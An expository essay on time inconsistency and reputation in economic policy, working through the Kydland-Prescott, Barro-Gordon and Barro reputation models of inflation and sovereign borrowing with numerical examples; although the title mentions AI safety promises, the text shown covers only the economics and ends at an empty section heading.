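# When reputation can replace binding commitment: central banks, sovereign debt and AI safety promises

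## Why governments are tempted to break promises, and what reputation means

An economic policy is time-inconsistent when it is best at the time a government announces it but stops being best once other people have relied on it. A central bank promises low inflation, firms and workers sign wage contracts based on that promise, and the bank then finds that a burst of inflation would do some good. A government borrows abroad, spends the money, and finds when repayment is due that it has better uses for the cash at home. In both cases the promise may have been sincere, but people have since acted on it, and the government cannot change what they did. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what could hold a government to its word in this position. One candidate is a law or a contract. Another is reputation, because a government that will want people to believe it again has something to lose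 by breaking its promise.

The standard statement of the problem is *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977). It showed that leaving a central bank free to choose its policy can do harm, even when everyone agrees on the goal and the policymaker knows exactly how the economy works. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, a later survey of the debate, describes an obvious weakness in the earlier argument for binding a central bank by rules, which was that a central bank with a free hand could always adopt a good policy anyway.

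Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. Suppose society does best if nobody builds there, but once houses exist, it makes sense to protect them with costly dams and levees. A government announces that it will build no levees. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they can predict that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. Patents raise the same problem. The prospect of a patent encourages research, but once somebody has made the invention, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely. Few people would propose cancelling patents for that reason, because doing so would plainly discourage future inventors. Kydland and Prescott complained that economists ignored the equivalent effect when they gave advice about inflation.

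Their general argument needs only two periods. Let g₁ and g₂ be the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of private people, and S the welfare of society, which depends on all four. When period 2 arrives, x₁ is history, so the government picks the g₂ that makes S largest with x₁ fixed. Somebody choosing the whole plan in period 1 would count one more effect of g₂:

(∂x₁/∂g₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

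The term in front measures how much expectations of later policy change what people do today. The bracket measures how much society gains or loses from that change. Choosing policy afresh each period gives the best plan only if one of the two is zero. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) puts roughly the same two conditions in words: expectations about policy must matter for private decisions, and those decisions must have an external effect, meaning a consequence for others that the person deciding ignores. For example, the household that builds on the flood plain does not count the cost of the levee to everyone else.

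Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs the entire future at every date, and they are explicit that short-sightedness is not the problem. People's forecasts of later policy choices have effects now, but the policymaker has no way to make his successors, or himself later on, take those effects into account when they choose. *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (Chari 1988) contrasts this problem with older work on a person who makes a plan and then comes to want something else. In the policy problem, preferences stay fixed, and the trouble arises because more than one party is deciding.

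### The inflation game

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give the monetary case in a form simple enough to solve in two lines. The public moves first and forms an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, which it builds into wages and prices. The government then chooses actual inflation, π. Its cost for the period is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where a and b are positive numbers. The first part is the harm from inflation, which grows faster and faster as inflation rises. The second part is the benefit from surprise inflation, the amount by which actual inflation exceeds what the public expected. A negative z is a net gain.

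When the government acts, πᵉ is already fixed. One more unit of inflation adds aπ to the harm and brings a benefit of b, so the government raises inflation until aπ = b, that is, until

π = b/a

The government's best choice is inflation of b/a, whatever inflation the public expects. Anyone who knows a and b can calculate this, so people expect b/a and the government chooses it. Because the inflation surprises no one, the government doesn't get the benefit that tempted it, but the economy still has the inflation.

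*Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy* (Rogoff 1986) explains why the public doesn't expect zero inflation, even though everyone would benefit if it did. Millions of people form expectations, and none of them can affect the inflation rate. Each wants an accurate forecast, because a bad forecast means a bad wage contract. Someone who expected zero inflation as a gesture of good faith would only hurt himself.

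The possible values of π and πᵉ give four cases. The cost in each case is a multiple of b²/a, so we use b²/a as the unit.

| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost, in units of b²/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises zero, the public believes it, and the promise holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion: the public foresees the government's choice | b/a | b/a | 1/2 |
| The government inflates when the public expected zero | 0 | b/a | −1/2 |
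| The government holds to zero when the public expected b/a | b/a | 0 | 1 |

Inflating lowers the government's loss by exactly 1/2 whatever the public expects, from 0 to −1/2 if people trusted the promise of zero inflation and from 1 to 1/2 if they did not. Merely announcing zero inflation therefore changes nothing. The government would be better off if it could bind itself to zero inflation, because its loss would then be 0 instead of 1/2. The loss is largest, at 1, when the government keeps its promise but the public did not believe it. Wages have then risen to match inflation that never comes, so labour is too expensive and unemployment rises.

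Barro and Gordon point out that the optimal inflation rate is independent of expected inflation, πᵉ, only because the benefit of surprise inflation is linear in their model. With other cost functions, it would vary with πᵉ. The upward pull on inflation depends less on the choice of formula. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), works through a version in which the government dislikes departures from a target unemployment rate, and the target is below the rate at which the economy settles by itself. Inflation under discretion is again above zero, and a government that cares more about unemployment gets more inflation but no more jobs. The parameter a, which represents the cost of inflation, is harder to justify. Barro and Gordon admit that economists have no very convincing account of why inflation as such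 is so costly, though the public plainly thinks that it is. If the true a is small, b/a is large, and their model implies a lot of inflation.

### Why a well-meaning government wants surprise inflation

So far, b stands for an unspecified benefit. It could be political, such as a boom before an election, but the result is more interesting if the government wants only what its citizens want. Barro and Gordon give such a government two kinds of honest motive.

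One reason for a government to create surprise inflation is to raise employment. Employers and workers fix wages in advance, based on the prices they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more, and unemployment falls below its natural rate, the level it would reach without monetary surprises. Economists call this relation the expectational Phillips curve. Lower unemployment benefits society only if the natural rate is too high to begin with. Barro and Gordon suppose that it is, because income tax and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society as a whole. Without such a distortion, the government has no reason to surprise anybody. In Rogoff's version of the game, this is the case when k, the number that represents the distortion, is zero.

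The other motive is revenue. A government bond pays a fixed sum of money, so unexpected inflation reduces the real value of what the government owes. Barro and Gordon put the American public debt in 1981 at around $1 trillion, so each extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the Treasury, more than the $8 billion the Federal Reserve raised by creating money that year. Raising money this way does no damage at the time, because the bondholders have already lent. Other taxes discourage work or saving, so a government that cares about its citizens has a reason to prefer surprise inflation.

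But people expect the government to break its promise. The same problem arises with taxes on capital. In Chari's example, the government plans low future taxes to encourage investment, but wants to tax that investment heavily once it is in place. In the Academy's extreme case, a government that cannot bind itself and needs enough money will tax income from existing capital at 100 per cent, so nobody saves.

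Economists disagree about how much of the inflation of the 1970s this theory explains. The Academy credits it with explaining why many countries kept promising to bring inflation down and failed. Stokey is more doubtful. She suspects that many of the biggest policy blunders came from incompetence or pressure from special interests, and she suggests that the inflation of the 1970s may be an example of good intentions misapplied. The two accounts could both be partly right. The theory also assumes that the public forecasts well, which Kydland and Prescott conceded in 1977 was still open to debate. But their argument still holds if people can only partly predict how policy will respond to circumstances.

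### The borrower's version

Government debt follows the same sequence, with lenders in place of the public. Lenders decide first, based on what they expect the government to do later. Once the government has spent the loan, repaying means sending abroad resources that it could use at home. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, observe that a government that does not pay has chosen not to, unless the sum due exceeds all the foreign exchange the country could raise by any conceivable means. Lenders to a state mostly cannot go to court and take its property, as an ordinary creditor would, so a country's net worth is no guide to how much it is safe to lend, as Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986) note in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk*. Lenders foresee this and lend only as much as they think they can deter the government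 from keeping. Eaton and Gersovitz therefore hold that the mere possibility of repudiation, an outright refusal to pay, can cut off lending even if it almost never happens. According to Cole and Kehoe, the usual explanation of why governments repay at all is that they fear damaging their reputation with future lenders, though Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff have argued that this fear cannot support lending by itself.

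### Commitment, credibility and two meanings of reputation

In this literature, commitment means an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible, or harmful enough to the promiser to deter it, at the time of acting, so even a sincere speech is not a commitment by itself. Discretion means choosing the best action anew each period, with no binding promise. Stokey writes that "Rules imply commitment, while discretion implies its absence." Credibility is the degree to which others expect a promise to be kept. In the inflation game, it depends on how close πᵉ is to the inflation rate the government announced. A government can have credibility without commitment if people have some other reason to expect it to keep its promises, and reputation is meant to be that reason.

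Reputation matters only if there is a future and the government cares about it. The discount rate, r, measures how much the government marks down future gains and losses against present ones. A loss of 1 next year counts as 1/(1 + r) today, which is 0.95 at a discount rate of 5 per cent and 0.5 at 100 per cent. Rogoff considers a policymaker who heavily discounts whatever happens after his term of office. A chance that the relationship will end next year has much the same effect as a higher discount rate.

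Economists use the word reputation for two different mechanisms that are easily confused. In one, reputation as punishment, a government behaves well because a breach would make people expect bad behaviour afterwards. Barro and Gordon's repeated version of the inflation game works this way. Everybody in the game already knows what the government wants and what it can do, so they learn nothing about its character from a breach. They do stop expecting low inflation for a while, and the prospect of this deters the government from breaking its promise.

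Reputation can be modeled as the public's belief about a policymaker whose type it cannot observe. Backus and Driffill's *Inflation and Reputation* uses a method developed by the game theorists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Barro's (1986) *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* applies the same approach to the cost function above. A committed policymaker always keeps the promise, while an opportunistic one keeps it only while doing so benefits him. In Barro's model the two types want the same things, but the opportunistic one cannot bind himself. Reputation is the probability that observers assign to the policymaker being the committed type. One episode of high inflation permanently reduces that probability to zero, because a committed policymaker would never have allowed it.

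A year of zero inflation raises the number, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount. Call the public's present probability α, and let p be the chance, in the public's estimation, that an opportunistic policymaker would also deliver zero inflation this year. After a year of zero inflation the new probability is

α / (α + (1 − α)p)

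If α = 0.2 and p = 0.5, then out of 100 policymakers, 20 are committed and 80 are opportunistic. All 20 committed policymakers deliver zero inflation, and so do 40 of the opportunistic ones. Of the 60 with a clean record, 20 are committed, so one clean year raises the probability that a policymaker is committed from 1 in 5 to 1 in 3. If p stays at 0.5, a second clean year raises it to 1 in 2.

How much people learn from a year of zero inflation depends on p. If every opportunist would have kept inflation at zero that year (p = 1), the clean record is no evidence, and the probability that the policymaker is committed stays at 0.2. That probability rises to 1 if no opportunist would have done so (p = 0). Expected inflation also depends on p, because the public expects b/a only from an opportunist who has stopped pretending. In the example, the chance of meeting one is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so expected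 inflation in the first year is 0.4 times b/a. A committed policymaker who delivers zero inflation that year bears a loss of 0.4 in the units of the table. The loss falls to 0.33 in the second year because the public is a little more trusting.

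## Reputation as the threat of lost trust: the Barro–Gordon model

A government that plays the inflation game only once chooses inflation of b/a, and everybody knows it will. Barro and Gordon repeat the game every year without end, which gives the government something to lose. The government announces an inflation rate, π*, and people believe it as long as last year's inflation matched what they had expected. Otherwise, they expect b/a for one year. The government then has no reason to deliver anything other than b/a, so inflation matches expectations again, and people go back to believing π* the year after.

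### What cheating gains and what it costs

Suppose people expect π*. Keeping the promise costs the government (a/2)π*². If it cheats, its best choice is b/a, which costs (a/2)(b/a)² − b(b/a − π*). The difference between the two is the gain from cheating, which Barro and Gordon call the temptation:

temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π*)²

The temptation to cheat is largest when the government has promised zero inflation. It disappears when π* = b/a, because the government would choose that rate even without a promise.

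The cost of cheating arrives a year later, when the economy has inflation of b/a instead of π*. Let q = 1/(1 + r) be the discount factor. The loss that deters the government, which Barro and Gordon call the enforcement, is

enforcement = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π*²]

The government keeps its word if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation. The square bracket equals (b/a − π*)(b/a + π*), so for any π* below b/a the common factors cancel and the condition becomes

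b/a − π* ≤ q(b/a + π*)

or, solved for the promise,

π* ≥ (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

The right-hand side is the lowest inflation rate that one year of distrust can sustain, and it is above zero whenever q is below 1. At a promise of zero, the gain from cheating and the loss from distrust are the same size, but the loss comes a year later and so counts for less. Promising slightly more than zero closes the gap, because even a small increase in the promised rate noticeably reduces the gain from cheating, while doing so little harm that a year of inflation at b/a would still be almost as large a loss.

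If b/a is 10 per cent and q is 0.9, a discount rate of about 11 per cent, the lowest sustainable inflation rate is 10 × 0.1/1.9, or about 0.5 per cent. In units of b²/a, a promise of zero inflation gives a temptation of 0.5 and an enforcement of only 0.45, so nobody should believe it. At the lowest sustainable rate, both are about 0.449. Inflation then does less than 0.3 per cent of the harm it does under discretion, so a fairly patient government gets nearly everything a binding commitment would have given it.

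Reputation restrains an impatient government much less. With q = 0.5, the lowest sustainable inflation rate is 3.3 per cent. Barro and Gordon therefore expect high inflation in wartime, when a government cares most about the present and most values revenue from surprise inflation. They say rapid money creation in wars and in some poorer countries fits the model. They also admit that a government with no credibility problem might choose to use inflation as a tax on cash, which would explain some of the same facts.

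Barro and Gordon point out that the failure to reach exactly zero inflation depends on the formula for the policymaker's losses. In *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, Oh and Garfinkel (1990) model a central bank whose losses depend on its squared misses from an inflation target and an output target. Let Δ be the gap between the output the bank wants and the economy's natural output, and f the weight it gives to inflation. Cheating reduces the bank's losses once by Δ²/(1 + f), while each year of distrust raises them by a larger amount, Δ²/f. If the bank weighs the two targets equally, the threat of a single year of distrust is enough to keep inflation on target for any q of at least 0.5.

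### How long the distrust lasts

The argument does not depend on people forgiving after exactly one year. If distrust lasts n years, the factor q in the condition becomes q + q² + … + qⁿ. If it lasts for ever, the sum is q/(1 − q). Zero inflation is sustainable once the sum reaches 1. With q = 0.9, two years of distrust give 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and permanent distrust gives 9, which means the loss from cheating is nine times the gain. With b/a still at 10 per cent, the lowest sustainable inflation rates are as follows.

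| Discount factor q | Discount rate | One year of distrust | Two years | Permanent distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 233% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

The threat of permanent distrust can hold a government to zero inflation if its discount rate is below 100 per cent, but not if the government is sufficiently impatient, as the last row shows.

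In this version of the model, there is no reason for distrust to be brief. The government never cheats in equilibrium, so the punishment never happens, and a harsher threat has no downside. Barro and Gordon compare permanent distrust to capital punishment. But the fact that a threat works well doesn't mean people will carry it out, and Barro and Gordon concede that they have no satisfactory way to say which length of punishment will prevail. They can rule out only a length of zero, because a government that could restore its reputation instantly would have nothing to fear.

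The length of a "year" in the model also matters, because it stands for the time during which the government benefits from surprise inflation before people can adjust. Rogoff notes that zero inflation is always attainable if this time is short enough and there is no limit on how long the punishment can last. If people could revise their wage contracts every quarter but still spent a full year distrusting a government that cheated, the loss from breaking a promise of zero inflation would be about 3.7 times the gain, at an annual discount factor of 0.9.

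### Why nobody has to decide to punish

The Barro–Gordon model would have a problem if the public had to choose to punish the government by expecting high inflation. High expected inflation hurts everyone, and each worker would prefer to leave the punishing to others. Minford argues in *A Political Model of Credibility* that such threats cannot support reputation when voters are individually insignificant and well informed about what the parties want. In his view, a party can only choose between discretion and a commitment backed by penalties.

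Rogoff rejects the charge that the model has a free-rider problem. As in the one-year game, each person wants an accurate forecast. After a breach, other people expect 10 per cent inflation and the government will deliver it, so a worker who asks for a 10 per cent rise is protecting his own wage. In a normal year the same self-interest leads him to expect 0.5 per cent, because he knows the government fears raising everyone else's expectations. The punishment results from millions of people each forecasting accurately, and no one has to sacrifice anything to carry it out.

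This answers the worry about motives, but Minford is still partly right. People expect high inflation after a breach only because they expect others to expect it, and the model doesn't explain how they all came to share that pattern of expectations.

### From cooperation to coordination

In the worked case, 0.5 per cent is only the best of the possible outcomes. If people expect 3 per cent, and would expect 10 after any departure from it, the government delivers 3. Every rate from 0.5 to 10 per cent satisfies the condition, including the rate under discretion, which needs no threat to sustain it. Varying how long distrust lasts adds more possible outcomes. Rogoff adds others, in which a breach makes people temporarily expect inflation above b/a and the government has to deliver that higher rate to regain their trust. He doesn't think such severe punishments are plausible here, but they can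 sustain lower inflation than ordinary distrust of the same length, so the usual calculation doesn't necessarily find the lowest possible rate.

Barro and Gordon choose among the outcomes by assuming that the government starts by announcing the best rate it can sustain and that people believe it. Rogoff is "extremely uncomfortable" with this step, because governments have obvious reasons to make false announcements and the theory began from the observation that the public doesn't believe mere words. He concludes that repeated-game models "replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem". The government no longer needs a law to make low inflation worth its while, but millions of people who never meet still have to settle on the same rate, the same definition of a breach and the same period of distrust. He therefore thought it premature to infer, as some economists had, that concern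 for reputation makes legal limits on monetary policy unnecessary. The same government, with the same patience and the same economy, may have inflation of 0.5 or 10 per cent depending on what people happen to expect, which seems to me too large a role for luck in a theory of policy.

The model also treats a small breach the same as a large one. If the government promises 0.5 per cent inflation and delivers 0.6, expected inflation jumps to 10 per cent, just as it would if the government had delivered 10. Rogoff calls this perhaps the most implausible feature of the model. It would be more natural for expected inflation to rise a little when actual inflation rises a little. Requiring that might also remove many of the surplus equilibria, though he warns that it could remove the good ones too.

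If people let small breaches pass, the government may chisel away at its promise. Alnowaihi and Levine (1994), in *Can Reputation Resolve the Monetary-Policy Credibility Problem*, address this with a "chisel-proof" condition: when the central bank departs slightly from low inflation, the private sector must never gain by acquiescing. An earlier paper, *Monetary Policy and Reputational Equilibria*, uses the same condition to derive the length of the punishment instead of assuming it, and arrives at a single low-inflation outcome. This answers the objection that the punishment is arbitrary. However, Alnowaihi and Levine's low-inflation result applies if the private sector can coordinate, and Rogoff doubted that it can.

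### A known last period

Suppose everyone knows that the game ends in year 10. In that year the government has no future trust to protect, so it chooses b/a, and people expect b/a whatever happened before. A breach in year 9 therefore can't worsen expectations for year 10, so the government chooses b/a in year 9 too. The same reasoning applies to year 8, and so on back to the first year. Reputation therefore has no effect in any year, however patient the government is.

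Barro and Gordon reply that the game has no known end, only some chance of stopping in any year. This uncertainty weakens reputation but does not destroy it. If q is 0.9 and there is a 10 per cent chance of stopping each year, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the lowest sustainable inflation rate rises from 0.5 to about 1 per cent.

Officials do have fixed terms, but Rogoff shows that reputation can still restrain a policymaker who cares even slightly about what happens after he leaves. To apply his argument to the worked case, assume that a governor counts a loss in the first year after his term at only a tenth of its size, and that his successor will keep inflation at 0.5 per cent if people still trust the bank. That small concern is enough to hold inflation to 6.8 per cent in his last year, instead of 10. Because there is now some trust to lose in the last year, the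 same backward reasoning that unravelled the arrangement shows that he can sustain 3.1 per cent in the year before it, 1 per cent in the year before that, and about 0.6 per cent a year earlier still.

Reputation can also survive a definite end if the one-year game has more than one possible outcome. People can then expect the worse outcome in the final year after a breach, and the better one after good behaviour. Rogoff constructs a two-year example in which this threat sustains zero inflation in the first year. Reputation can also survive if the public is unsure what kind of policymaker it faces, but "reputation" then means something quite different.

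### Promises with exceptions

Barro and Gordon also consider a promised inflation rate that varies with circumstances, because surprise inflation is worth more in some years than in others. Suppose that b/a is 5 per cent in ordinary years and 15 per cent in emergencies, that each is equally likely, and that people must set wages before they know which it will be. Under discretion, inflation is 5 or 15 per cent and people expect 10. The ideal rule subtracts 10 percentage points from both, so prices fall by 5 per cent in ordinary years and rise by 5 per cent in emergencies. This keeps the surprises the same as under discretion but lowers both average and expected inflation from 10 per cent to zero.

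In an ordinary year, this requires the government to push inflation below what people expected. Doing so may cause a recession, even though holding prices steady would be better once that year has come. Barro and Gordon describe this as building credibility when doing so does little harm, to use it when it is most valuable. One year of distrust cannot enforce the ideal version, just as it cannot enforce zero inflation, so the government ends up somewhere between the ideal and discretion.

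A promise with exceptions works only if people can check afterwards whether an exception applied. Otherwise, a government that wants to cheat can call any year an emergency.

### When nobody can tell cheating from error

Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, considers a case where the public cannot check what the central bank intended. The bank sets the money supply, but inflation also depends on how much money people want to hold. The bank has to forecast this demand, and the public never sees the forecast. When inflation is high, the bank may have intended it or may have misjudged demand.

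The public can still use a threshold. In the equilibrium that Canzoneri studies, as Rogoff describes it, people expect zero inflation until the actual rate exceeds the threshold, and then expect the high discretionary rate for one period. A bank that aims for a little extra inflation gets more employment now, but raises the chance that inflation will exceed the threshold. If the threshold is set at the right level, the bank does best to aim for zero inflation.

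Forecast errors still push inflation above the threshold from time to time, so the public now sometimes punishes a bank that has not cheated. The public knows the bank has not cheated, because the threshold makes cheating unprofitable, but it cannot excuse the bank for that reason, since a bank that expected to be excused would cheat. Forecast errors that are independent from year to year can therefore produce runs of high inflation, because a year of distrust follows an unlucky year.

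This also weakens the case for harsh punishment. The threat of permanent distrust does no harm if it is never carried out, but it would be very harmful if one bad forecast could trigger it. Barro and Gordon had already suggested that the best length of punishment in that case is probably finite. The best scheme may also be much more complicated than a single threshold, which makes it even less plausible that the public would find it unaided.

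Oh and Garfinkel show why people wouldn't believe the bank if it published its forecast. In their model, the bank is supposed to create more money when it foresees higher demand for money. If people took its word, it would overstate the forecast by Δ/(1 + f), and its money creation would then look exactly like honest policy while producing the surprise it wanted. The bank would be better off if it could prove it was telling the truth, but it can't. Oh and Garfinkel conclude that reputation cannot improve on discretion when the public never observes the forecast. That seems too strong, since Canzoneri's threshold uses only the inflation rate, which people can see.

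It is also debatable how much a central bank knows that others don't. Rogoff points out that private forecasters with the same public data should be able to reproduce the central bank's forecast. If its advantage is early access to figures from the banks, publishing those figures later is enough to restore the ordinary threat of lost trust, provided the central bank is patient.

### Why a central bank may want to be hard to read

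Canzoneri's model takes the public's ignorance as given. Cukierman and Meltzer (1986), in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*, suggest that the bank may have created some of it. Their policymaker has political aims: he likes to stimulate the economy but dislikes rapid money growth. The weight he gives each shifts unpredictably over time, and only he knows the current weights.

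Rogoff illustrates the advantage of this with a one-period example. Let the policymaker's loss be π²/2 − x(π − πᵉ), where x is the value he places on surprise inflation. He always chooses π = x. Suppose that x is 0 or 2 with equal probability. If people can see x before they form their expectations, inflation never surprises them, and his loss is 0 or 2, which averages 1. If they cannot see it, they expect inflation of 1. When x is 0, he delivers less inflation than they expected, but his loss is 0 because he places no value on surprises. When x is 2, he delivers more, and his loss is again 0 because the gain from the surprise exactly offsets the harm from the inflation. His average loss is therefore 0 when x is hidden, compared with 1 when people can see it.

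People are right on average in both cases, so the policymaker hasn't fooled them systematically. He has shifted the surprises to when he wants them, as the government did under the promise with exceptions. Here, though, the surprises serve his own changing aims, and Cukierman and Meltzer do not claim that they benefit society.

In their full model the game repeats and the policymaker's preferences change only gradually, so people can learn about them from past money growth. Precise control of the money supply would make this easy, so the bank may choose a less precise method and accept more erratic inflation to keep its intentions obscure. In *Credibility, Ambiguity and Asymmetric Information with Wage Stickiness*, Levine and Pearlman (1994) extend the analysis to an economy with overlapping wage contracts and still find a role for ambiguity.

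Rogoff doubts that obscurity would suit every central bank. It might help one that is stuck with high expected inflation anyway. A bank that people trust to keep inflation low has more to lose from obscurity, because the public will punish the bank for errors more often if it is hard to understand.

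## Reputation as a belief about the policymaker: Backus–Driffill and Barro

In Barro and Gordon's model, reputation can't restrain inflation in any year if people know which year will be the policymaker's last. Suppose people think there is a small chance, say 5 per cent, that the policymaker will never inflate. An opportunistic policymaker then has a reputation to protect even in the next-to-last year. Inflating would reveal that he is opportunistic, while holding back would keep people unsure and lead them to expect less inflation in the last year. Even a chance this small can keep inflation at zero for most of his time in office.

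Kreps and Wilson developed the method for markets in which an established firm may fight a newcomer at a loss to look like a firm that always fights. Backus and Driffill applied it to monetary policy in 1985. A year later Barro published a version that keeps the cost function of the original inflation game and is easier to solve. He wanted to fix two problems in his work with Gordon. That model required a game with no end, and it allowed a range of inflation rates rather than predicting one.

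### What people know and what they see

Barro's policymaker takes office in year 0 and leaves after year T, and everybody knows T. The committed type delivers zero inflation every year, while the opportunistic type sets inflation each year to minimize the present value of losses from then on. People see only the inflation rate. They start with a probability α₀ that he is committed, which Barro suggests reading as the share of committed people in the pool of potential policymakers.

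The opportunist's only worthwhile options are zero inflation, which hides his type, and b/a, the rate he would choose if he had no reputation to protect. Any rate in between would gain him less and still expose him, because the committed type always delivers zero inflation. Once he is exposed, every remaining year brings the outcome under discretion, with a loss of 1/2 in units of b²/a.

The last year, T, can be the end of a term of office, but Barro also reads T more loosely as how long differences between policymakers last. The form of his results doesn't change as T grows.

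### Cheat this year or next

Expected inflation in year t, as a share of b/a, is eₜ. The policymaker's loss in year t is eₜ with zero inflation and eₜ − 1/2 if it inflates, so the immediate gain from cheating is 1/2, as in the one-year game.

An opportunist with a clean record can compare cheating now with waiting one more year. Over the two years, the losses are

cheat this year: eₜ − 1/2 + (1/2)/(1 + r)

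cheat next year: eₜ + (eₜ₊₁ − 1/2)/(1 + r)

Later years don't matter to the comparison, since he is exposed by then on either plan and loses 1/2 a year. The two sums are equal when

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)/2

which means expected inflation next year of (1/2)(1 − r)b/a. If people are going to expect less than that next year, he does better to wait and surprise them then. If they are going to expect more, he should cheat now. With r close to zero, the dividing line is half of b/a.

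A policymaker with a discount rate of 100 per cent or more never imitates the committed type. He inflates at once, because even complete trust next year would not make waiting worthwhile. The threat of permanent distrust in Barro and Gordon's model fails at roughly the same degree of impatience, and for a similar reason, since exposure in Barro's model also lasts until the end of the game.

### Why imitation becomes random

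Near the end of the game, people cannot be certain what an opportunist will do. To see why, suppose that r is close to zero, T = 10, and in year 9 people believe the policymaker is committed with probability 0.25.

If people were sure that an opportunist would deliver zero inflation in year 9, they would learn nothing from seeing it. Their belief that the policymaker is committed would stay at 0.25, and they would expect inflation of 0.75 of b/a in year 10, when every opportunist inflates. That is above the dividing line, so an opportunist would inflate in year 9 instead of waiting. If people were sure that an opportunist would inflate in year 9, zero inflation that year would convince them that the policymaker was committed. They would then expect no inflation in year 10, so an opportunist would keep inflation at zero in year 9 and inflate a year later, when people trusted him completely.

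The belief that an opportunist imitates a committed policymaker in year 9 with probability 1/3 is consistent. If the policymaker doesn't cheat that year, Bayes' rule raises the probability that he is committed from 0.25 to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3) = 0.5. People then expect inflation of half of b/a in year 10, which leaves an opportunist indifferent between cheating in year 9 and waiting until year 10. Barro rules out the other candidates in much the same way and so arrives at a single prediction.

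This is awkward because an indifferent policymaker has no particular reason to choose a probability of 1/3 rather than 1/2. Barro concedes that the difficulty seems to arise whenever an equilibrium involves randomising, and he can say only that no other choice would serve the policymaker better. The policymaker must also hide the randomising, because anyone who saw it would know that the policymaker was not the committed type.

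Rogoff finds it implausible that a central bank decides when to inflate by a series of coin flips, but he shows that the coin flips aren't essential. In his variant, a policymaker who breaks the promise suffers a one-off loss, which is larger for some policymakers than for others. Each has a definite plan, and those who would lose less inflate earlier. The public still can't predict what will happen next year, because it doesn't know how much its policymaker would lose. So the probability of 1/3 can also describe the share of opportunists who hold out for another year.

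### How belief grows

Once imitation is random, the same numbers fix the path of belief. Let αₜ be the probability, at the start of year t, that the policymaker is committed, and pₜ the probability that an opportunist with a clean record imitates him that year. People meet inflation only if they have an opportunist who stops pretending, so

(1 − αₜ)(1 − pₜ) = (1 − r)/2

The chance of zero inflation is whatever remains, (1 + r)/2. Bayes' rule divides the old belief by exactly this chance, which gives

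αₜ₊₁ = αₜ / [(1 + r)/2]

An opportunist certainly inflates in the last year, so the chance of zero inflation in year T is just the chance that the policymaker is committed, and α_T = (1 + r)/2. Working backwards from there,

αₜ = ((1 + r)/2)^(T + 1 − t)

The starting belief α₀ doesn't appear in this formula. It determines only when random imitation begins, which is the last year the path is no higher than α₀. Before then, people have enough doubt to make waiting worthwhile, so an opportunist always imitates. People know this, so they learn nothing from those clean years.

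If α₀ is above (1 + r)/2, the opportunist imitates with certainty until the last year and then inflates. If α₀ is below ((1 + r)/2)^T, he starts to randomise in year 0. As α₀ shrinks towards zero in a game of fixed length, he becomes more likely to inflate immediately, and the outcome approaches ordinary discretion.

### A worked case

Let T = 10 and α₀ = 0.05, and let r approach zero. The formula gives a belief of 0.5 in year 10, 0.25 in year 9, 0.125 in year 8 and 0.0625 in year 7. For year 6 it gives 0.031, which is below the existing belief of 0.05, so random imitation begins that year. The opportunist must then imitate just often enough for zero inflation to raise belief from 0.05 to 0.0625. This requires the overall probability of zero inflation to be 0.05/0.0625 = 0.8, so the opportunist chooses it with probability p = 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79.

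The last column follows 1,000 policymakers, of whom 50 are committed and 950 are opportunists.

| Year | Belief that he is committed | Chance that an opportunist imitates | Expected inflation, share of b/a | Opportunists who first inflate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.2 | 200 |
| 7 | 0.0625 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 100 |
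| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 |

For the first six years, nobody inflates and nobody expects inflation, even though 19 out of 20 policymakers would break the promise if they gained by it. Then these opportunists start to randomize between keeping the promise and inflating. The number of policymakers with a clean record falls from 1,000 to 800 in year 6 and halves in each of the next three years. The 50 committed policymakers all keep their clean records, so by year 10 they make up half of the remaining 100. An opportunist who inflates surprises people only once. After that, he delivers inflation of b/a every year until the end of the game, and people expect it.

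The random phase is one year shorter in Barro's table than in these figures because the table rounds down where his formula for the starting date implies rounding up.

The starting belief can be far smaller than 5 per cent. When r is close to zero, each halving of α₀ adds one year to the random phase, so even if α₀ were one in a million, an opportunist would be certain to imitate the committed type in all but the last 20 years of a long game. If the game has no last year, any positive α₀ keeps him at zero inflation for ever, as long as his discount rate is below 100 per cent. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, he would gain 0.5 at once by cheating but lose 5 in present value, because people would never again mistake him for the committed type.

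Impatience matters more. In the worked case with a discount rate of 50 per cent, an opportunist no longer imitates with certainty in any year and instead randomises from year 0. Expected inflation from year 1 onwards is then only a quarter of b/a, because an impatient policymaker needs more trust from the public next year than a patient one does before he will wait. But people still expect some inflation in every year.

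### A recession caused by doubt

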